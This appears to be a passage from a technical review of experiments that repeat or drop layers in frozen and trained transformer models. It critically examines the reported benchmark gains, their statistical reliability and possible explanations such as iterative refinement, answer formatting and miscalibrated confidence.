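Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), comes much closer to this test. He scanned Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers, using the same 16-question probes. Repeating the best single block, (24, 35), which has 11 layers, raised the mathematics score by 0.1203 and the emotional-intelligence score by 0.0900, on scales from 0 to 1. Repeating only layers 29 to 33 raised them by 0.0644 and 0.0975.

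He then repeated one layer at a time, running it two to eight times in total, which made 448 versions. Running layer 10 three times raised the mathematics score by 0.0774, more than repeating the five-layer block had. No single layer raised the emotional intelligence score much. The largest gain was 0.0131, from repeating layer 27, which also lowered the mathematics score.

These figures are very coarse because they come from only 16 questions. The unaltered model scored 0.8763 in mathematics, and repeating the best block added 0.1203, bringing the score to 0.9966. That gain is equivalent to about two cube-root questions. Because the new score is almost the maximum, the probe has no room left to distinguish a good block from a better one.

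Ng also tested 3,024 combinations of blocks, trained a small statistical model on the results, used it to rank two million more combinations, and tested the top 100. Repeating layers 28 to 33 together with layers 43 and 44 gave a slightly larger combined gain than the best single block (0.2210 against 0.2104), with eight extra layers instead of 11. Repeating layers 19, 43 and 51 gained 0.0328 in mathematics and 0.0824 in emotional intelligence. These three layers are far apart, so repeating one block of adjacent layers can't explain their gain.

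To settle the comparison, Ng took 397 of the best versions from all these searches and measured them again on 120 mathematics questions and 139 emotional-intelligence scenarios. He looked for the versions that no other version beat on both size and combined score. There were four:

| Layers repeated | Extra layers | Mathematics | Emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | +0.0179 | +0.0945 |
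| 31–33 | 3 | +0.0207 | +0.0972 |
| 30–34 | 5 | +0.0279 | +0.0979 |
| 26–33 | 8 | +0.0279 | +0.1009 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gives 94% of the emotional-intelligence gain from repeating eight layers, and 64% of the mathematics gain. This contradicts the premise that repeating a single layer does nothing, at least for this model. The main result in *One Layer, +12%*, a hobbyist's scan of 667 configurations of a small model, also comes from a single layer.

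Ng nevertheless reads the table as confirmation, because all four versions repeat consecutive layers and the gains level off as the block gets longer. He proposes that a core unit "somewhere around layers 30–34" performs a complete reasoning operation, and that repeating neighbouring layers as well adds a little useful context. He acknowledges that layer 33 counts as both a block and a single layer.

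Accepting this reply means abandoning the original argument. If the unit is layers 30 to 34, repeating layer 33 alone should achieve nothing, because it is only one of the five layers. But if layer 33 is a unit by itself, there is no group of layers that has to stay together. The best version in the table also leaves out layer 34, the last layer of the proposed unit, and still scores slightly higher than the version that repeats the whole unit. The difference is probably too small to mean anything, but if the unit worked only when whole, the version that repeats all of it should score much higher. Gains that start with one repeated layer and then level off are what we would expect from iterative refinement.

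The emotional-intelligence gains are also hard to explain. Repeating any single layer raised the score by at most 0.0131 on the small probe, but repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.0945 on the larger set. The small probe's 16 scenarios may have been unrepresentative. The starting score may also be wrong, since every gain is a difference from one measurement of the unaltered model. If that model lost points on the larger set for some incidental reason, such as writing its ratings in an unexpected form, almost any small change that fixed the problem would appear to gain the same amount. The four gains are consistent with this, since they all lie between 0.0945 and 0.1009. Scores on the larger set for the less promising versions among the 397 would test this explanation, because those versions should also have gained about 0.09.

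### How much of a gain survives a second test?

When many versions are tested, part of the best one's lead is probably luck, as in Naim and colleagues' search for layers to delete. A gain that would be convincing in a single planned comparison can therefore be unremarkable for the best of many versions. If k versions are equally good and their scores differ only by independent random errors, the best score is expected to exceed the average by about 1.5 standard errors for k = 10, 3.0 for k = 448 and 3.6 for k = 3,240.

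Scores in Ng's scans aren't independent, because neighbouring blocks share most of their layers. This reduces the effective number of tries, but it also makes a smooth patch of good scores weaker evidence than it appears. If repeating layers 24 to 34 happens to correct two cube roots, repeating layers 24 to 33 may well correct the same two, and the patch would look coherent even if neither repeat improved the answers to other questions.

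Ng was right to measure a second time, and the results suggest that much of the original advantage was temporary. The highest combined gain in the search was 0.2397, but on the larger sets the best of all 397 versions gained 0.1288. The 11-layer block that came first in the single-block scan, with a gain of 0.2104, is missing from the final table. If Ng measured it again, its gain must have fallen to 0.1288 or less. Luck may not explain the whole drop, since the larger mathematics set also has different questions, half of them square roots.

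The second round corrects for luck in the first, but Ng also used it to pick the final four, so confirming their exact order would require a third set of questions. That second selection alone is unlikely to explain a gain near 0.1, but it could explain the differences of 0.0007 to 0.0064 between versions. Identifying where a circuit begins and ends would depend on those smaller differences.

### Do similar vectors reveal a reasoning phase?

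Ng has separate evidence for his division into encoding, reasoning and decoding. After the first post, a reader named Evan Maunder ran one sentence through a model in English, Mandarin and Base64 and compared the vectors at every layer. The vectors became similar within a few layers, stayed nearly identical through the middle of the stack and separated again near the end.

In the follow-up, Ng also varied the content, giving Qwen3.5-27B a statement about photosynthesis and a line of verse about the moon, each in English and Chinese. Averaged over all layers, the cosine similarity was 0.920 for the same content in two languages, 0.882 for different content in the same language, and 0.835 when both differed. These values are all high because vectors at the same layer share a large common component, so Ng subtracted the average of the four vectors at each layer and recalculated the cosines.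 Pairs with the same content were now clearly the most similar from about layer 10 to layer 50, and pairs with the same language but different content pointed in opposite directions. Ng takes this opposition as a sign that the model actively separates content from language.

The subtraction produces most of that opposition by itself. After it, the four vectors sum to zero. If they have equal length, which we can set to 1, then

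0 = ‖sum of the vectors‖² = 4 + 2 · (sum of the six cosines)

so the six cosines must add up to −2. If the two same-content pairs have cosines of 0.8, the other four must average −0.9, whatever the model is doing. The high similarity of the same-content pairs is a real finding, but the negative values add nothing to it.

A larger experiment in another of Ng's posts, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, mostly avoids this problem. He tested four models from different developers on 64 sentences, covering eight topics in eight languages. With 64 vectors of equal length, the subtraction forces the average cosine to −0.016, only slightly below zero. In all four models, sentences again grouped by topic in the middle layers and by language near both ends of the stack. In the middle layers, for example, a Hindi sentence about photosynthesis was closer to a Japanese one on the same topic than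 to a Hindi one about cooking.

For Qwen3.5-27B, the post reports average cosines of 0.902 for the same content in different languages and 0.891 for different content in the same language. It labels these as values after the subtraction, but they are almost certainly from before it, because centred cosines could not average near 0.9 unless a few vectors were far longer than the rest. The small gap between the two averages probably understates the effect in the middle layers, because the averages include the layers at both ends, where language matters more.

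This is good evidence for a broad middle stage with a format that languages share, but not for small circuits within it. In Qwen3.5-27B the stage covers 35 to 40 layers, and nothing in the similarity curves distinguishes layers 30 to 34 from the rest of the stage. Its upper edge is also vague, since Ng places it at about layer 50 in one post and about layer 45 in the next. The experiment also doesn't show that the stage performs reasoning, because the model only had to read simple sentences.

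Ng uses the shared format to explain where repetition works. If a layer's input and output have the same format, an earlier layer can use the output when the model loops back. Near either end of the model, looping back would mix formats and hurt performance. This explanation fits his scans well, but it would make repetition tolerable for any run of middle layers, even a single layer. It therefore supports the idea of broad stages but not the claim that blocks are indivisible.

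### The replication on Devstral

Nine days after Ng's first post, the developer xlayn (2026) announced a replication and a search tool, llm-circuit-finder, in *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*. xlayn reported that repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B raised its logical deduction score from 0.22 to 0.76, and described such circuits as "indivisible cognitive units" of three or four layers. Their position varies between models. In Qwen2.5-32B, the block was layers 7 to 9, about an eighth of the way through the model's 64 layers.

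Each score came from 50 questions. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, each from n separate questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 11 of 50 (0.22) | 38 of 50 (0.76) | 6.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24 of 50 (0.48) | 32 of 50 (0.64) | 1.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 36 of 50 (0.72) | 39 of 50 (0.78) | 0.7 |

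Sampling error can't explain the change in logical deduction. The three-question gain on MBPP could easily be chance. The GSM8K result is uncertain. Because both versions answered the same questions, a proper test would compare their answers question by question. If the altered model solved eight new problems and still solved all the old ones, the probability of so one-sided a result by chance would be about 1 in 130. If it solved 14 new ones but lost six, the net gain would still be eight, but that would be only 1.8 standard errors.

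xlayn tried about ten configurations on a faster set of tests and kept the one with the highest score. The best of ten equally good configurations would be expected to lead by about 1.5 standard errors, nearly as much as the gain on GSM8K. The faster tests weren't identical to the final ones, which should reduce this effect, but for xlayn's later searches at least, the reasoning questions in the faster set came from the same benchmarks. If Devstral's search used the same questions, the final scores were not a fully independent check. Still, picking the best of ten can't produce a gain of 6.4 standard errors.

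The more serious doubt about logical deduction is the low starting score. Each question describes the order of five objects, and the model chooses one of five statements about it, so guessing gives 0.20. A capable 24-billion-parameter model that scores 0.22 either cannot do the task at all or is losing points for some other reason. The test asks the model to write out its reasoning, and a program then looks for the final answer in an expected format. If the unaltered model reached the right answer on 38 questions but used that format on only 11 of them, it would score 0.22 without guessing. If repeating the layers made it use the format every time, the score would rise to 0.76 with no improvement in deduction.

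The gain on GSM8K could also come from formatting, because the announcement gives the strict score, which counts only answers in one prescribed form. Comparing it with a more lenient score for the same answers would show how much of the gain is formatting. For logical deduction, someone would need to read the 50 answers from each version and count how many reached the right conclusion in any form.

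The announcement also claimed that no score got worse. Two days later, after running the full test suite on Devstral, xlayn reported that repeating the layers had improved GSM8K even more clearly but "lost a bit on the other categories". This makes the GSM8K gain more credible but weakens the general claim. The losses also fit poorly with Ng's experience that his two probes find better models overall. When xlayn chose configurations by mathematics and emotional intelligence, the resulting models were less capable at everything except mathematics, so xlayn added reasoning questions to the search.

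### Moving the edges in phi-4

While that discussion was under way, xlayn posted results for 38 ways of repeating three to six adjacent layers in phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The reasoning test had only 17 questions, so each answer changed the score by 5.9 points. The original model answered 16 correctly. Two of the modified versions answered all 17 correctly, twelve stayed at 16, and the other 24 did worse. The ranking added the changes in the reasoning and emotional intelligence scores, and both versions at the top were there because of one extra correct answer.

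One group of results does test what happens when the end of a block moves a layer at a time. These versions all begin the repeated run at layer 6:

| Layers repeated | Mathematics | Emotional intelligence | Reasoning, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7405 | 94.49 | 16 |
| 6–8 | 0.7806 | 95.70 | 16 |
| 6–9 | 0.8125 | 96.37 | 15 |
| 6–10 | 0.8168 | 95.62 | 17 |
| 6–11 | 0.7692 | 95.39 | 16 |

The mathematics scores rise and fall as Ng describes, peaking when five layers are repeated and dropping when a sixth is added. But the results for shorter blocks don't fit an indivisible unit, since repeating three of the five layers gives about half of the gain and repeating four gives 94% of it. The two other measures peak at different lengths. With so few questions, the sharp drop at layer 11 may not be real, but if it is, it is the best sign in these results that the block has an edge.

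Another of xlayn's claims is that Devstral got better at mathematics in particular when layers ran in the order 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16. This is middle-layer looping, in which each repeated layer acts twice in a row. If the gain is real, the model can benefit from extra passes through these layers without repeating the whole sequence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layers form an indivisible unit.

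## Do the gains from repeated layers hold up in controlled tests, and what explains them?

Ng and xlayn ran their repeated layers at full strength, so each one added a second full update to the residual stream. When other researchers tested this on more questions, it usually made a frozen model worse. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the text through a block of four middle layers six times in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 28-layer model. Its average score on 16 benchmarks fell from 55.6% to 37.9%. In the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, four passes lowered the score by 10.2 points and raised perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from about 13 to 1,054.

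Ng and xlayn used only two passes, which should do less damage. Chen and colleagues give conflicting results for two passes. Their main text describes a steady decline with every extra pass, but an appendix lists a gain of 0.51 points. The gentler method described below has the same gain, so the appendix figure may be a copying error. Westerhoff and colleagues found a small benefit from running layers 18–22 of Qwen3-8B twice. Plain repetition can therefore help a frozen model, but only with few passes and a well-placed block.

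### Smaller steps

Chen and colleagues propose dividing the block's usual update into smaller steps. Let g(x) be the block's output for an input vector x, and let F(x) = g(x) − x be what the block adds. They compare the block to Euler's method, which approximates a curve by following its slope in short straight steps. If the slope at x is F(x), a step of size h leads from x to x + hF(x). An ordinary pass through the block is one step of size 1, because x + F(x) = g(x).

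K plain passes take K steps of size 1 and so go K times as far along the curve, to vectors that the later layers never received in training. To cover only the usual distance, each step must have size 1/K. If x(k) is now the vector after k passes,

x(k+1) = x(k) + F(x(k))/K

= x(k) + (g(x(k)) − x(k))/K

= (1 − 1/K)x(k) + g(x(k))/K

With K = 2, each pass ends at the average of the vector that entered the block and the one that left it.

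For example, if a vector holds a single number, 2, and a block adds half the distance to 10, so F(x) = (10 − x)/2, one plain pass adds 4 and gives 6. A second plain pass adds 2 and gives 8. The first damped pass instead gives ½ · 2 + ½ · 6 = 4. The block would turn that 4 into 7, so the second damped pass gives ½ · 4 + ½ · 7 = 5.5. The damped result stays close to the 6 that later layers normally receive.

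Following the curve exactly would give 5.15, so 5.5 is also more accurate than 6. Chen and colleagues argue that damping should help because it is more accurate. But training fitted the later layers to the single step's 6, so a vector closer to the exact curve may not suit them better. Chen and colleagues' own experiments also count against the explanation. They tried three standard methods that usually follow a smooth curve more accurately than Euler's. One of them, the midpoint method, gives 5.0 in the example above. On the 16 benchmarks, all three scored 0.65 to 0.92 points below damped Euler steps, and below the unaltered model. They accept that the block does not behave like a smooth curve.

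A more modest reading is that damping helps because it changes so little. For small updates, two plain passes give approximately

x + 2F(x) + J·F(x)

and two damped passes give approximately

x + F(x) + ¼J·F(x)

where J is the matrix of derivatives for the block's update. The damped version adds the block's usual update once, plus a quarter of the block's response to its own output. Chen and colleagues often shrink even this difference by averaging the result with the output of an ordinary pass. Their method is therefore a small correction to the normal computation, and it doesn't give the model a full second attempt at anything.

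### A whole block or one layer at a time?

Chen and colleagues also compared repeating the block as a whole with repeating each layer in turn. They found that the two methods worked about equally well in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

This bears directly on whether the layers work as a unit. Suppose the block consists of layers 3 and 4. Both versions include each layer's response to its own output, ¼(J₃f₃ + J₄f₄). Repeating the whole block also adds

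¼(J₃f₄ + J₄f₃)

which are the responses of each layer to the other's output. In a block of four layers there are 12 such terms between different layers and only four within single layers. If the layers had to work together, most of the benefit should come from the 12 terms that disappear when each layer runs on its own.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average over the 16 benchmarks was 55.60% for the unaltered model, 56.11% when layers 12–15 were repeated as a block with damping, and 56.35% when they were repeated one at a time. On MMLU the ranking reversed, with Chen and colleagues reporting a gain of 0.34 points for repeating the block and a loss of 0.48 points for repeating single layers. Their best MMLU result on Llama-3.2-3B, a gain of 0.72 points, came from repeating single layers. These differences are too small to favour either method.

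The layer-by-layer version did tolerate fewer passes. With four damped passes per layer, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 55.24%, slightly less than without repetition. The comparison also covers only damped repetition, so it doesn't rule out a benefit that requires a second pass at full strength.

Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward sublayers, mostly did better when each layer was repeated in turn than when the whole block was repeated. In Moonlight-16B, repeating the whole block lowered accuracy on the harder ARC questions by 1.45 points, while repeating its layers in turn raised it by 0.51. Chen and colleagues think that a second pass through the whole block gives the routers slightly different inputs, so they pick different sublayers. That problem would be separate from whether the layers form a unit, but the results don't support the idea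 that the layers must stay together.

### The best length and position

To find the best length, Chen and colleagues repeated middle blocks of several sizes in Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two damped passes:

| Layers repeated | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 (all) | −27.73 |

These results look like Ng's pattern, with little effect from repeating one layer, a peak at a moderate length and harm beyond it, but the peak is within the margin of error that Chen and colleagues suggest. Repeating four layers gained only 0.37 points more than repeating one. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, repeating a different four-layer block gained 0.92 points on the same 16 benchmarks but lost 1.38 on the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, another four-layer block gained 1.33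 points on the benchmarks and lost 1.21 on MMLU. Chen and colleagues conclude from these reversals that the 16 benchmarks can't support claims about differences of less than a point.

The best position isn't sharply defined either. Of the 16 four-layer blocks tested in Qwen3-4B-Base, 13 improved the average. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, repeating layers 8–11 gained 1.33 points, and shifting the block by one layer in either direction still gained 0.66 and 0.36 points. Panuganti reports that shifting the block by one layer removes the benefit or does harm, but with damping the benefit only shrinks, which fits a broad region better than a unit with exact edges.

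The 27.7-point drop from repeating all 28 layers applies only to frozen models. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, models trained to loop generally did best when the whole stack was repeated.

### Did the researchers tune the settings?

According to their appendices, Chen and colleagues ran a separate search for each pair of model and benchmark, varying the block's position and length, the number of passes, the update rule and the way of storing keys and values. This contradicts their statement that they used one fixed recipe without tuning it for each model and benchmark. The search covered about 720 combinations, or 16 settings for each of 45 pairs. If all 16 settings were equally good, the highest score would still be expected to exceed the average by about 1.8 standard errors.

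They checked promising settings on MMLU and kept only those that lowered neither the 16-benchmark average nor the MMLU score. This sensibly guards against luck, but it weakens their summary that 87% of the 45 results were positive or neutral, because they had already discarded many settings that lowered scores.

Their largest gain was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The scores are consistent with a sample of 1,400 questions, which would make the gain 37 more correct answers. That is about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, without correcting for the search. On GPQA, the gain of 2.01 points is nine more correct answers out of 448.

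The reported gain from repeating layers 13–16 of Qwen1.5-MoE as a block with three passes also differs between two tables. On the harder ARC questions, it is 0.17 points in one and 2.30 in the other. A difference in how keys and values were stored might explain this, but the gain would then depend heavily on a detail that has nothing to do with reasoning.

For a fairer test, Chen and colleagues fixed the settings in advance and ran Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on 19 tasks. Two damped passes through layers 22–24 raised eight of the scores, by at most 1.14 points. Their table leaves out the tasks on which neither of two methods helped. They also repeated three layers as a block, although the stated recipe for mixture-of-experts models is to repeat four layers one at a time.

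In a later, stricter test, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, chose which layers of Qwen3-8B to repeat without using the benchmark questions. They based the choice on how well the altered model predicted held-out reasoning text. The looped model made 45 layer passes instead of 36. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 89.4% to 91.4%, and the probability of chance alone producing so large a difference was 0.06. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 76.0% to 76.6%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long to run as the looped model and scored significantly higher on MATH-500.

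### From 17 questions to 250

Panuganti's *CircuitProbe* searches for two kinds of circuit without using benchmarks. It runs a few sample texts through the model and measures how much each layer changes the vectors it receives.

"Stability circuits" lie in the first 10–25% of the model's layers. The first few layers change the vectors by very different amounts, and a stability circuit begins where neighbouring layers start to make changes of similar size. Panuganti suggests that the model's representation takes a usable form there and that a second pass refines it. "Magnitude circuits" lie in the last 5–15% of layers, where the changes are largest and vary most from text to text.

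*CircuitProbe* found both kinds in all nine models, but this is weak evidence that the circuits exist. Every model has some block with the highest score, and the last layers of a transformer normally change the vectors a great deal. The predicted positions were also the same whether or not the sample texts involved reasoning, so the measurements don't show that these layers are specific to reasoning.

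Panuganti tested whether repeating a predicted block helps, but only on small sets of questions. The reasoning probe appears to have had 17 questions, because the reported percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth. Qwen2.5-7B answered all of them correctly before any layers were repeated, so repetition could not improve its score. Repeating layers 3–5 kept the score at 17, and repeating layers 8–10 lowered it to 16. Panuganti interprets this as sharp sensitivity to position, but the two scores differ by only one answer. It is also unclear where the predicted block is, because a table in the paper gives layers 6–10 as this model's stability circuit.

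In Mistral-7B, repeating layers 2–4 raised the probe score from 29.4% to 70.6%, or from 5 correct answers to 12. On a broader test of 250 questions, the score fell from 52.8% to 47.2%. Panuganti ran the broader test on six models:

| Model | Parameters | Correct before, of 250 | Correct after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 100 | 106 | +2.4 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 41 | 66 | +10.0 |
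| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 150 | 151 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 123 | 135 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 132 | 118 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 126 | 122 | −1.6 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps models of up to 3 billion parameters and harms those with 7 billion or more. But for scores near 50%, the difference between two separate sets of 250 answers has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Only TinyLlama's gain is clearly larger than that, so the trend with size could be due to chance.

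The starting scores are also odd, because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did much better than the versions with two and five times as many parameters. The test counted an answer as correct if the expected text appeared in it, so some of these scores may depend on how the models phrase or finish their answers rather than on how well they reason.

### Gains in early layers

The studies disagree about where repetition helps. Ng's original block was slightly above the middle of Qwen2-72B. Chen and colleagues place most of their best blocks 45–60% of the way up the stack, and Lys and colleagues found their best blocks at about 40–60%. The stability circuits lie well below that range, and the magnitude circuits lie well above it.

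Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found the largest gains from repeating layers near the input. They repeated one layer at a time in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and tested the models on ten tasks. They describe the repeated part as a self-attention layer, but they report that it increases computation by one Nth in a model with N layers, which suggests that they repeated whole layers. Running a layer in the first tenth of the stack a second time raised scores by an average of 8.8% of their original value. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers mostly lowered scores. In two larger models, repeating the first layer raised scores by an average of 8.4% (Pythia 6.9B) and 6.8% (Llama 3.1 8B).

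Relative gains look large when the original score is low. A rise from 25% to 27% is a gain of 8%, although only two more answers in a hundred are correct. Some tasks were also very small, with as few as 39 questions. Eyal and colleagues give two different figures for the effect of repeating the first layer of Pythia 160M once on a task of picking the odd word out of a list. One is 7%, and the other is a rise from 0.25 to 0.34, which would be 36%.

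They also looked at how repetition changed attention. In the odd-word task, the other words attended less to the odd one when the first layer ran twice. But they examined only questions that the altered model got right and the original got wrong. Attention would tend to look more helpful on those questions whatever had caused the improvement. A comparison with questions that only the original model got right would show whether the change occurred only when repetition helped.

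These gains don't require repeating a whole block of layers. Repeating a single layer was enough, and it was often the first, which Lad and colleagues regard as an extension of the embedding rather than a place for reasoning.

### Small gains with averaging, and an image model

Lys and colleagues found a different way to keep the repeated vectors close to normal. After pass t, they average the vectors from all passes so far:

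x̂(t) = (x(0) + x(1) + … + x(t)) / (t + 1)

where x(0) is the vector from an ordinary run, and each new pass starts from the latest average. They chose the block, layers 10–13 in Gemma 2 2B, on a test of commonsense reasoning and then used it unchanged on five other benchmarks. On GSM8K the score rose from 25.0% to 26.0%, with a standard error of 1.2 points for each score. Four of the five scores rose and one fell, all by less than one standard error. A larger Gemma model improved even less, and results for Llama 3 8B were mixed.

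The most useful contribution from Lys and colleagues is a control that replaces the change caused by repetition with random noise of the same size. In Gemma 2 2B, repetition beat the noise on all six benchmarks. The margins are small, and the block was chosen to do well on one of the six, but the pattern suggests that the gains depend on the direction of the change, not just its size. In one example, the vectors also departed only slightly from their usual path, which Lys and colleagues take as a sign of a slight adjustment rather than a different computation.

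*Inference-Path Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers* (Rost, 2026) applied the method to DINOv3, a 12-layer image model. DINOv3 converted underwater photographs into vectors, and a simple classifier sorted these into 20 categories, such as octopus and turtle. Rost repeated each of the 66 possible runs of two or more consecutive layers, chose the best run on one set of photographs and measured it on another. Repeating it raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 2.3 to 3.3 points, depending on how many labelled photographs the classifier had.

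Rost then chose the best block to repeat for each category separately. About 15 of the 20 categories did best with a block different from the overall winner, and only two or three did best with no repetition. But with 67 options per category, the unaltered model would rarely come first even if repetition made no difference. The F1 score with all the labels rose further, from 85.5 to 87.5, but this version also chose the best classifier for each category, which raised the score by 1.5 points even without repetition. Every block had at least two layers, so the experiment can't show whether repeating a single layer would have done as well.

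The table brings together the main results. "Damped" refers to the smaller steps described above.

| Work | Model | Layers repeated | Size of test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Four middle layers, six plain passes | 16 benchmarks | −17.7 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 12–15, damped | 16 benchmarks | +0.5 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15–18, damped | About 1,400 questions | +2.6 points |
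| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3-8B | Nine extra layer passes | 1,319 questions (GSM8K) | +2.0 points |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3-8B | Nine extra layer passes | 500 questions (MATH-500) | +0.6 points |
| Panuganti | Mistral-7B | 2–4 | 17 questions | +41.2 points |
| Panuganti | Mistral-7B | Predicted early block | 250 questions | −5.6 points |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 10–13, averaged | 1,319 questions (GSM8K) | +1.0 point |
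| Eyal and colleagues | Four Pythia models | One layer in the first tenth | 2,942 questions in ten tasks | +8.8% of the original score |
| Rost | DINOv3 | Best of 66 blocks | 20 categories of photographs | +2.3 to +3.3 F1 points |

### What could explain the gains?

At least four explanations are possible, and different results may have different explanations. A jump of 41 points on 17 questions and a gain of half a point across 16 benchmarks may have unrelated causes.

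Ng's explanation is that repeating the block gives the model **a second pass of a reasoning procedure**, which requires the block to work as a unit. This explanation would gain strong support if repeating the whole block beat repeating its parts with equal compute, and if repeating the whole block improved reasoning but not equally difficult factual recall. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) sets out a comparison of this kind for a model trained to loop, in which nine layers repeat as a whole, in smaller groups or one by one, with equal compute. None of the studies above included the full comparison on a frozen model.

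The partial comparisons count against the idea that the gains come from repeating a whole block that does reasoning. Damped repetition works about as well when layers are repeated one at a time, Pythia gained from repeating a single layer, and DINOv3 gained on a task with no step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues report large gains in quantitative subjects. On MMLU, one setting raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 5.9 points in college physics and 5.6 points in school mathematics. But the physics gain amounts to only six questions, and the average over all 57 subjects fell by 0.11 points. With so many subjects, some would rise by several points by chance.

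If the middle layers gradually refine a shared prediction, repeating some of them might refine it further. This would explain why repeating layers helps a little at many positions, why repeating a single layer can help, and why the repeated vectors must stay close to normal. The comparison with noise in Gemma 2 2B is also consistent with this explanation. The idea that smaller steps trace a curve more accurately failed its test, because the more accurate methods did worse. Refinement could still be right in the looser sense that a layer tends to correct errors when applied to its own output.

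One could test this with the tuned lens. On ordinary text, the correct token should rank higher immediately after the repeated layers, and this should happen for most middle layers, even when only one is repeated. A reasoning procedure confined to one block would instead help only when that block is repeated, and a change in answer format would not improve the ranking of words in ordinary text.

Repeating layers might improve results by making the model finish its answers, state them in the expected form or become less confident in its predictions. Lower confidence can reduce a model's loss without making it more accurate. Suppose the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Halving the scores before they are converted to probabilities changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The loss falls to 1.39, but the wrong token is still the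 more likely one.

Sukthanker and Cameron found that many repeated blocks lowered perplexity only by spreading probability more evenly, so they rescaled each version's confidence before comparing blocks. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that, in a model trained to repeat its layers, rescaling alone cut the loss from 2.64 to 2.26 with a single pass. Chen and colleagues present lower perplexity on LAMBADA as a sign that their method preserves fluency, but they don't report rescaling confidence. Perplexity fell more in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B (7.30 to 7.01) than in the base version (4.25 to 4.19), as we might expect if repetition mainly reduced excess confidence, which is common after instruction tuning.

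A change in confidence alone can't explain better accuracy on questions where the model picks a single letter, because rescaling the letters' scores doesn't change their order. Changes in format can affect written answers more. Sukthanker and Cameron fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-parameter model with a repeated block, and part of its gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have run out of space. A rule that forced the ordinary model to answer before running out of space raised its accuracy from 44% to 54%, while the model with the repeated block reached 48% without the rule. When both models had the rule, the one with the repeated block still led by 57.3% to 54.8%, so finishing answers explained much of the gain but not all.

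Testing the unaltered model with a lenient scorer, a forced answer or an example of the right format would separate this explanation from the others. If any of these removes the difference between the unaltered model and the one with repeated layers, repetition has not improved the model's reasoning. This check matters most for the largest gains, such as Mistral-7B's on 17 questions and Devstral's on logical deduction, where the original models scored low enough that a formatting problem is plausible.

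Repeating the middle layers might improve a model by partly restoring abilities that were weakened during post-training. In this stage, developers usually train a model that already predicts text to follow instructions and hold conversations. If this explanation is right, repeating the same block should improve the instruction-tuned version but not its base version, given the same questions and prompts.

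This can't be the general explanation, because several models without such training also gained. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 1.05 points on the 16 benchmarks. The Pythia models, which had only their original training, and DINOv3, which was never trained to follow instructions, improved too. The explanation could still account for part of the gains in particular instruction-tuned models, including Ng's. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 1.30 points and the base version only 0.34, but these gains aren't directly comparable because the base version was tested with five worked examples before each question and the instruction-tuned version with none.

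## Can training produce blocks of layers that can be repeated or removed?

An ordinary language model trains with all its layers in one fixed order. Layer 12 always receives the output of layer 11, so the training loss never depends on what layer 12 would do with its own output.

Repeating layers in a frozen model may fail because the layers receive unfamiliar input, rather than because they don't form a block. Several methods avoid this ambiguity by deleting or repeating layers during training, and the resulting models can be compared with ordinary ones.

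### Training with missing layers

*Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) introduced LayerDrop, which skips layers at random during training so that developers can later extract a shallower model. At each step, every layer has the same chance of being skipped, usually 0.2. At that rate, a 16-layer language model runs about 13 layers per step on average.

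This training didn't harm the full model, whose test perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 18.3, compared with 18.7 for the same design without LayerDrop. Fan and colleagues then removed every other layer, leaving eight. Without further training, the smaller model had a perplexity of 20.8 on the validation texts, and fine-tuning lowered this only to 20.6. Models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after the same cut. If the layers drop out independently, eight or fewer of the 16 run in only about 0.7% of training steps, so the model still worked with far fewer layers than it had usually used in training.

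Removing consecutive layers was harmful, though, especially the first or last half of the stack. Training may explain this too. The layer just below a given layer is missing in a fifth of training steps, but the eight layers below it are all missing in only about 2.6 steps in a million (0.2⁸). Removing every other layer leaves only gaps of one layer, which are common in training.

LayerDrop should discourage discrete blocks. If each layer is kept with probability 0.8, a four-layer block that worked only as a whole would be complete in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of training steps. The model would perform better if its computation were spread out so that each layer was useful without its neighbours. The method therefore produces removable layers rather than removable blocks, which would presumably require dropping whole runs of layers together during training.

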